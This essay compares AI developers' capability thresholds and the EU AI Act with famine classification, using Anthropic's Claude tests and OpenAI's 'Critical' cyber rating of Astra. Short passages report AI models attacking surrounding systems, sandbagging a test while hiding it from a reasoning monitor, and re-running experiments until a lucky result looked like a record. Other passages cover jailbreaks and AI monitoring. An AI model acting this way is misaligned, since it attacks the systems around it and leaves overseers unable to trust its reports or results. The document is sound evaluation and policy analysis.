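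| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Builds attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

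When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must secure it against theft. If the model is High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If it is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely in-house. When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had not specified these for any area when it published the framework.

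In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach. When OpenAI designated Astra "Critical" two weeks later, its description of the cybersecurity threshold still matched the 2025 wording.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research.

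| Threshold | What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of weapon | Significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, vetting of users who need exemptions, and security controls |
| New kinds of weapon | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and use a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and advise governments on detecting the likeliest threats |
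| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work and have AI check it, run ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour and safeguards, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports |

A fourth threshold covers AI systems that people trust with sensitive work and that could plausibly sabotage it. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the ability that made Astra "Critical" at OpenAI would not by itself cross any of Anthropic's thresholds.

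The plans in the table are also weaker than what Anthropic thinks safety requires. For new kinds of weapon, it recommends that developers have a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. But Anthropic "cannot commit to following" these recommendations on its own, because it fears that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

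Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was the only one of 12 developers to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI research. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the weapons level if it helps people with low or moderate resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber level applies the same standard to high-impact attacks. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding to expected harm on the same scale.

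DeepMind defines two capability levels for AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Both levels require tighter security, and the second requires the strictest. Before a wide release, DeepMind also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

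### From a description to a test

Testers can't work out what to measure from words like "significantly" and "meaningful". Anthropic accepts this, and writes that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its testers therefore have to choose a threat model, a task that stands in for the danger, a pass mark and a safety margin.

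In its May 2025 system card for the model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a trial that shows how this works for known kinds of weapon. The threshold had almost the same wording then, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

The threat model was a person with a basic technical background who wants a biological weapon and uses an AI model as an adviser. Because it would be unethical to have volunteers build such a weapon, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. One group had only the internet, while the other also had a model with its safeguards removed. Experts graded the plans on the main steps.

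Anthropic based its pass mark on rough assumptions about how many people might attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. It estimated that a fivefold improvement in scores would add significant risk, but that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. The gap between the two figures was the safety margin.

The group without a model scored 25 percent on average, and the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Reaching the lower mark of 2.8 times would have required a score of 70 percent. Reaching the upper mark of five times would have required 125 percent, which is impossible. The trial could therefore show that a model was below the lower mark, but no model could have reached the upper one. The result was also sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had scored 22 percent, the same 63 percent would have been almost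 2.9 times as much, past the lower mark.

The bigger weakness is that testers score a written plan as a stand-in for building a weapon. A person with an excellent plan may still fail in the laboratory, and a model may help with laboratory work in ways that a written plan doesn't capture. Famine analysts also use stand-ins, such as arm circumference in place of weight-for-height, but they can compare the two measures in surveys of the same children. Nobody can check scores for weapon plans against real weapons. Testers can add other evidence, such as questions about laboratory problems that expert virologists find hard. A model that outscores the experts can answer those questions, but a novice might not be able to use the answers.

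Safety margins are hard to set for the same reason. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) says that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. In October 2024, it replaced the figure with a general requirement to estimate how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities.

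### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic's threshold for automated research looks easier to apply because it includes a number. The number refers to "effective scale-up", which combines growth in computing power with gains in the efficiency of training methods.

Suppose that in a normal year a developer trains with three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient. The effective scale-up is 3 × 3, or 9-fold. A second normal year multiplies that by 9 again. Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two normal years' progress in one, so the threshold in this example is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a single year. Doubling 9 to get 18 would be a mistake, because progress multiplies from year to year. In general, the speed-up is

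log(scale-up this year) / log(scale-up in a normal year).

Developers infer an effective scale-up from models' scores on many tests because they can't measure it directly. They therefore have to decide which tests to combine and how many points on the combined scale equal a normal year of progress.

Measuring a speed-up also requires knowing how much progress a normal year brings. Anthropic requires a doubling of both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If this year's scale-up is 81-fold and a normal year's is 9-fold, this year equals two normal years, so the speed-up is exactly 2. If a normal year's scale-up is 12-fold, the speed-up is 1.77, and if it is 7-fold, the speed-up is 2.26.

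Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress. Scores improved roughly two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, than among other models. But several curves fitted the data well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. Anthropic's threshold is much higher if it treats the faster trend as normal than if it uses the older, slower one.

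It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research rather than extra staff or computing power. If computing power still triples each year, an 81-fold scale-up requires methods to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

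Cotra uses a simple model in which progress on methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In this model, tripling the pace of progress with the same computing power requires labour to rise by three squared, or ninefold. Cotra puts the necessary increase today at about tenfold, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to fit, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In May, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions (METR, 2026).

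Finally, Anthropic must judge that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued. It can also count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided on that basis in November that it had met the threshold.

According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in a later study of Anthropic that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a 9-fold scale-up, that interval runs from a 17-fold to a 729-fold scale-up. Surveyors can narrow the interval around a death rate by visiting more households, but more test scores wouldn't establish how fast progress would have been without AI.

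### A threshold that is easy to calculate

The EU's AI Act uses a simpler test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications).

A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts. A common method is to multiply the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, by the number of pieces of text it trains on, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion pieces of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25. Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer.

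The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the figure, or of learning that it will. It then has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues note that the developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, under which it gives the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough for these rules to apply, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is dangerous enough.

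The Act needs these exceptions because the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations two years later using about 1.1 × 10^24, far below the Act's figure. Bengio and colleagues add that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including using more computing power when it answers. A small model trained on biological data may also be more useful to a weapon-maker than a much larger one trained mostly on ordinary text.

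Still, the figure is reasonable for the EU's purpose, because exceeding it leads to testing and paperwork, which are a small burden if the model turns out to be harmless. It would be a poor basis for halting a model's development.

### How much the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, first published a grading of 12 developers' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process.

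Researchers scored each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. "We will" earned a higher score than "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency. The analysis column below covers how a developer decides what level of risk it will accept and turns that into thresholds.

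| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

A developer that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall but only 39 percent on risk analysis, the lowest of the four groups of criteria. No developer reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Unless a developer defines this, outsiders cannot tell whether its thresholds are in the right place.

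The exact ranking deserves less weight. Different graders could easily have changed Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, which was based on a version of the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped write the third-placed framework, from the Abu Dhabi company G42. Most importantly, the grades measure developers' written promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can score well for having thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model.

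### How the thresholds compare with those for famine

The IPC sets a numerical threshold for each of its three famine measures. AI developers use few numbers, mostly for AI research, such as Anthropic's doubling of the pace of progress and OpenAI's equivalent progress in a fifth of the time. They define the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, where a single misuse could kill many people, in words. But Anthropic's doubling threshold is no easier to apply than its weapons thresholds, because a number helps only if people agree on how to measure it.

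Two teams assessing an AI capability can disagree even when they look at the same evidence, whereas two competent survey teams in the same district should find similar death rates, apart from sampling error. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration of its research below a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

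Few others can join that argument. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The IPC committee's inference about deaths in Gaza was also open to dispute, but its critics could read the data and the reasoning.

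The IPC applies one standard to every country, but each AI developer sets its own, so two equally dangerous models could get different findings because different companies made them. For self-improvement, OpenAI's Critical level is five times the pace of 2024, while Anthropic's threshold is twice a baseline that may change. If a normal year brings a 9-fold scale-up, a year at OpenAI's pace would bring 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold for Anthropic. OpenAI also judges help with known biological weapons against the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

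AI developers can revise their own thresholds, whereas no government can revise the famine thresholds for its own country. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had put specific thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had scored above the draft's cybersecurity thresholds.

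Developers need some freedom to revise their thresholds, because a fixed definition that turned out to measure the wrong thing would not protect anyone. Anthropic has had to clarify its automated-research threshold twice in 2026, and it publishes a log of its changes. A developer could keep that freedom and still judge each model by the thresholds in force when its testing began.

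## Acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out

A developer often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, because thresholds are written in words and tests only approximate the danger. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began applying the safeguards for a threshold once they could no longer show that a model was below it.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the company's policy at the time, which required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" it. This rule reversed the usual burden of proof. A developer whose tests were too poor to rule out a crossing would have to build safeguards, rather than treat the model as safe until tests showed otherwise.

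### How the rule differs from the famine grades

| Finding | What the evidence has to show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Famine with reasonable evidence | Two thresholds clearly passed and the third probably passed | A famine classification, which obliges nobody to act |
| Risk of famine | A realistic chance of famine in a plausible worst case | A warning |
| Cannot rule out | The model may already be above the threshold | The developer applies the safeguards for that threshold |

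The AI rule needs about as little evidence as a risk-of-famine statement, but it has firmer consequences than a famine classification. The uncertainty also differs, because a risk of famine depends on events that may never happen, such as a flood or a siege, while a model either has an ability now or lacks it. Better tests could therefore, in principle, settle the AI question at once.

The IPC could not simply adopt the AI rule. Donors would then have to respond as they would to a famine wherever the Famine Review Committee could not decide, as in northern Gaza in May 2024, and in every hungry district that an army had closed to surveyors. Food sent to one district is not available for another, but filters on one AI model take little protection away from other models, so a developer can act on weaker evidence than donors can.

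Taken literally, though, the rule would cover every model, because no test can prove that an ability is absent. A developer has to decide how unlikely a crossing must be to count as ruled out. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a figure when it invoked the rule. One company might act at a probability of 2 percent and another at 30 percent, and both would say that a crossing could not be ruled out.

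### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first used the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on the new safeguards before it had a model that needed them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but thought one of the next models might.

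The test results for Opus 4 did not show a crossing, although its result in the plan-writing trial was only just within the range Anthropic considered acceptable. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. It ruled out a need for the next level up, and said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

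The safeguards were narrow. Separate AI classifiers screened users' messages and the model's replies, and blocked material that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic aimed them at "universal jailbreaks", techniques that repeatedly get past a model's refusals, because someone making a weapon would need help with many steps. It did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up.

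Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are so large that such a limit could give Anthropic time to notice a theft. If they took up a terabyte and an intruder could send out only 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take about 28 hours. The classifiers needed moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

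Nine months later, Anthropic still did not know whether Opus 4 had needed these precautions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, said in February 2026 that the company lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had run a well-resourced randomized controlled trial in the meantime but had not yet published the results.

This history partly supports the rule. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger, it would have released models without the protections during those nine months. But the same evidence is also consistent with a long false alarm. Karnofsky thinks the policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, but is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

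### The grey zone

Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for when a developer cannot show that a risk is low but also cannot show that it is high. The early safety frameworks assumed that a developer would cross a single line, early enough to avoid imposing serious risk on anyone and with evidence strong enough to persuade governments and competitors to act too. Karnofsky now considers that assumption a mistake and expects developers to remain in the grey zone for a long time.

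A test can leave a developer unable to either rule out a crossing or confirm one. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be above or below a threshold, and uses a test that 95 percent of models above the threshold would pass, along with 40 percent of those below. If the model fails, the probability that it is above the threshold drops to about 8 percent. If it passes, the probability rises only to 70 percent. The test is good at clearing weak models but cannot show that a strong one is dangerous. As models improve, they all pass, and the developer needs a harder test that only a dangerous model could pass.

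As with famine relief, cheaper measures need less evidence. Classifiers are fairly cheap and easy to remove, but halting development is expensive. Karnofsky argues that a company that halted alone on ambiguous evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm while its competitors carried on. Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to such a pause in February 2026.

The argument that competitors wouldn't halt over a risk that merely cannot be ruled out is reasonable, but a 30 percent chance of catastrophe is just as large when rivals are unconvinced. "Cannot rule out" can therefore justify a company's own safeguards even if it isn't enough to bring about a wider halt.

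### OpenAI's rating for biology and DeepMind's alerts

OpenAI took the same approach to biology. In June 2025 it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold. In July it gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its users.

The rating was still precautionary when OpenAI released Astra 14 months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra passed the marks on three of four laboratory-knowledge tests, and that studies of people working in real laboratories might change the conclusion.

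One of those three passes depended on the assumption of danger. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80 percent, or 48 correct answers. Astra scored 63 percent, equivalent to 38 correct. But OpenAI also counts the many questions that Astra refused or only partly answered as correct, because a user who got around the refusals might obtain the answers. This adds the equivalent of 16 questions and raises the score to 90 percent. Astra knew enough to pass only if it knew at least ten of those 16 answers.

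Google DeepMind tries to act earlier by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that a model triggers a warning while the company still judges it to be below that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks, and DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The alert is closer to an IPC projection than to the cannot-rule-out rule, since it concerns what the next versions of a model may be able to do.

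### Astra from August to September 2026

In cybersecurity, OpenAI got through the grey zone in less than a month.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still paused |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold |
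| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI made the August announcement after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, whose results it did not publish at the time. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which required isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

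OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

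Not every delay that summer followed from the finding that a crossing could not be ruled out. The two-week training pause was a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, citing both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra.

### The tests behind the Critical finding

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. The test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets in turning each one into an attack. OpenAI suspects that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then broke in using a different published flaw it remembered.

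OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another internal test, modelled on software that OpenAI uses, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and Sol into one.

The most direct evidence came from attacks on real, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised it for safety but could not offer it ideas or steer its research.

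After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Outside testing gave a more mixed result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. One attack ran commands on a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The browser attack in Irregular's tests worked when the sandbox, the barrier that contains a compromised web page, was switched off.

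| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. There were seven Elite challenges, so failing all of them is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35 percent.

Irregular's failures do not cancel OpenAI's successes, because a working attack proves that a model can carry it out, while a failed attempt may only mean that the model needed more time or better tools. It is harder to say whether OpenAI had shown attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, as its threshold requires. It described two such targets in its expert-led tests. The previously unknown flaws that Astra found in other software make the finding plausible, but concluding that the threshold had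 been crossed still required judgement.

Between August and September, OpenAI's evidence went from strong preliminary results to working attacks of the kind the threshold describes. Testers can safely run an attack on a browser in a laboratory and see whether it works. They have no equivalent test for biological weapons, which probably explains why Anthropic's question about Opus 4 stayed open for so much longer.

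### Whether the framework allowed the release

The 2025 framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model if it had safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it required such safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders decide. The framework also called for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecast would become Critical, so the steps of 7 August were part of the policy rather than voluntary.

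It is less clear whether OpenAI complied with its duty to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI paused some work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it restarted the large run four days before announcing that the model was Critical.

If the duty began only with the September finding, OpenAI had already described what its safeguards must do about malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. If the duty began in August, some development went ahead before OpenAI had published even that description. A stricter reader could also object that the description sets out aims rather than a testable standard.

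OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had not promised to update it in time, but the delay meant it had to work out the requirements for a Critical model while already developing one.

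OpenAI had substantial evidence for its safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. At Astra's rate, someone making ten independent attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of getting past the model at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on classifiers, monitors and restrictions on suspicious accounts. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, although OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that it then had to counter.

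The public also got a more limited version of the model, which can review and patch code but refuses to build demonstration attacks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. In OpenAI's tests, this version completed 2.4 percent of requests for such attacks, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92 percent.

Protection against the model's own misbehaviour is harder to assess. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, though it had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that deliberately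 and secretly underperformed.

This makes the cannot-rule-out rule more important for later models, because a low score will be weaker evidence that an ability is missing. It does not weaken the Critical finding, because a model cannot produce a working attack by underperforming.

### Earlier protection and a weaker signal

The Astra case is the best argument for the rule. For 25 days, OpenAI trained and tested a model that turned out to meet its highest threshold. If it had waited for proof, it could have done that work under weaker controls. Its earlier monitoring had already missed the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI discovered only a week later, according to Fortune. OpenAI would have added some of the new controls anyway in response to the break-in, but it extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use because of the August finding.

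The rule becomes less informative the more often developers use it. Suppose a developer releases ten models, three of which are above a threshold. If it says of all ten that it can't rule out a crossing, it protects against all three, but any given model it names has only a 30 percent chance of being above the threshold. If better tests let it clear six of the seven safe models, that chance would rise to 75 percent for each of the remaining four.

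OpenAI's biology ratings already have this problem. ChatGPT agent and Astra both have a precautionary High rating, so readers cannot tell from the rating alone whether the danger grew in the 14 months between them. Anthropic's wording also confused a commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that the company was treating as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but the estimated danger may be very different.

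Developers could keep the early protection and give outsiders more information. They could publish a rough probability that the model has crossed the threshold and say which higher levels they have ruled out, as Anthropic did for Opus 4. They could also name the evidence that would settle the question and set a date to review it, much as the IPC did in its warning for Baidoa. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Opus 4, but it did not specify a date or test result at which it would do so.

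## Concluding that a threshold has not been crossed when tests no longer measure it

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not show that the model was below a threshold. In 2026 it became unsure about two other thresholds, one for automated research and one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. But it kept concluding that its models had not crossed them, even though many of the tests that had once supported that conclusion no longer worked.

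### How the evidence disappears

Some tests can only rule an ability out. Once every new model passes such a test, it is saturated and can no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that the company's main set of AI research tasks has become saturated and "no longer provides evidence" that its models fall short.

A pass may still be evidence that a model is above the threshold. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is, and every model above the threshold would pass the test. A pass raises that chance to 45 percent if 30 percent of models below the threshold would also pass, but only to 21 percent if 95 percent of them would. A developer that drops a test as soon as its model passes is assuming something like the second case, usually without knowing how many models below the threshold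 would pass.

A low score can also mean that testers failed to draw out a model's full ability. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools), which is below the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental one, which is above the 40-hour mark. Anthropic also found a bug that had restricted some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, though fixing it did not change the company's earlier conclusions.

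Models that recognise a test, or deliberately do badly on it, can make a low score meaningless too.

Finally, nobody can directly observe the outcome a threshold is meant to prevent. The automated-research threshold concerns how much a model will speed up work on its successors, but a recent rise in test scores reflects help from earlier models. As Anthropic put it, "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." Famine surveys also lag behind events, but with AI the evidence doesn't arrive until the next model is ready.

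### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research, and rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe "very low". It listed five pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems | Solved about 21 of 45 |
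| First set of AI research tasks | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| Second set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the rule-out mark of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought it would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
| Pace of improvement | Roughly steady for about a year, with low confidence |

The two sets of research tasks no longer supported the conclusion. Anthropic had chosen a score of 0.6 to represent an entry-level researcher, based on the task designer's judgement, and Opus 4.6 had passed it. The software problems still showed a limit to the model's ability, but fixing software is only part of research, so the conclusion rested mainly on the survey.

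The staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. They said it could not manage a vague task over a week and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. Anthropic acknowledged that it was "getting harder to demonstrate" with concrete tests that the model was far from automating all its research.

### Why METR found the evidence inadequate

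METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 reassured it, as did months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

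Most of METR's objections concerned the survey. The lowest answer staff could give was that the model had less than a 50 percent chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. Someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 percent, so the survey could not show whether the probability was above 10 percent. That is the level above which acting is justified when a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

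Five of the 16 respondents first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of these exchanges. Checking only the alarming answers can move the result in only one direction. A nutrition survey would have the same bias if its team remeasured only the children it had recorded as malnourished.

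The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff were told that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Based on its own trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. The sample of 16 people was small, too. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all had agreed, about 17 percent of its technical staff could still have disagreed.

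METR's broader objection was that AI can speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. If models ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose only the direction, progress could become much faster. Evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher therefore does little to show whether it had crossed the part of the threshold that concerns the pace of progress.

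Anthropic's response, as METR describes it, was limited. METR expected Anthropic to correct its claim that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, because one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question. The second version of METR's review assumed this correction. During the review, Anthropic also sent METR unpublished evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. These made the risk look lower to METR, but it still needed the outside evidence to call the risk very low.

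### Mythos Preview and the turn to judgement

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, made the question harder. In a new survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with the respondents would lower these numbers, but this time it did not do so.

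Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been crossed mainly because, in its own daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The official in charge of its safety policy made this judgement after talking to staff and watching their work. Anthropic conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", and that its judgements of what models can do were becoming more subjective.

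It published a few failures to illustrate the point. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code, until a lucky measurement looked like a record. In another, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which a user kept finding errors, even after asking twice for a fact-check. A researcher who worked like this would need close supervision. But a few chosen examples do not show how often the model fails, and an assistant with these faults could still make a research team much faster.

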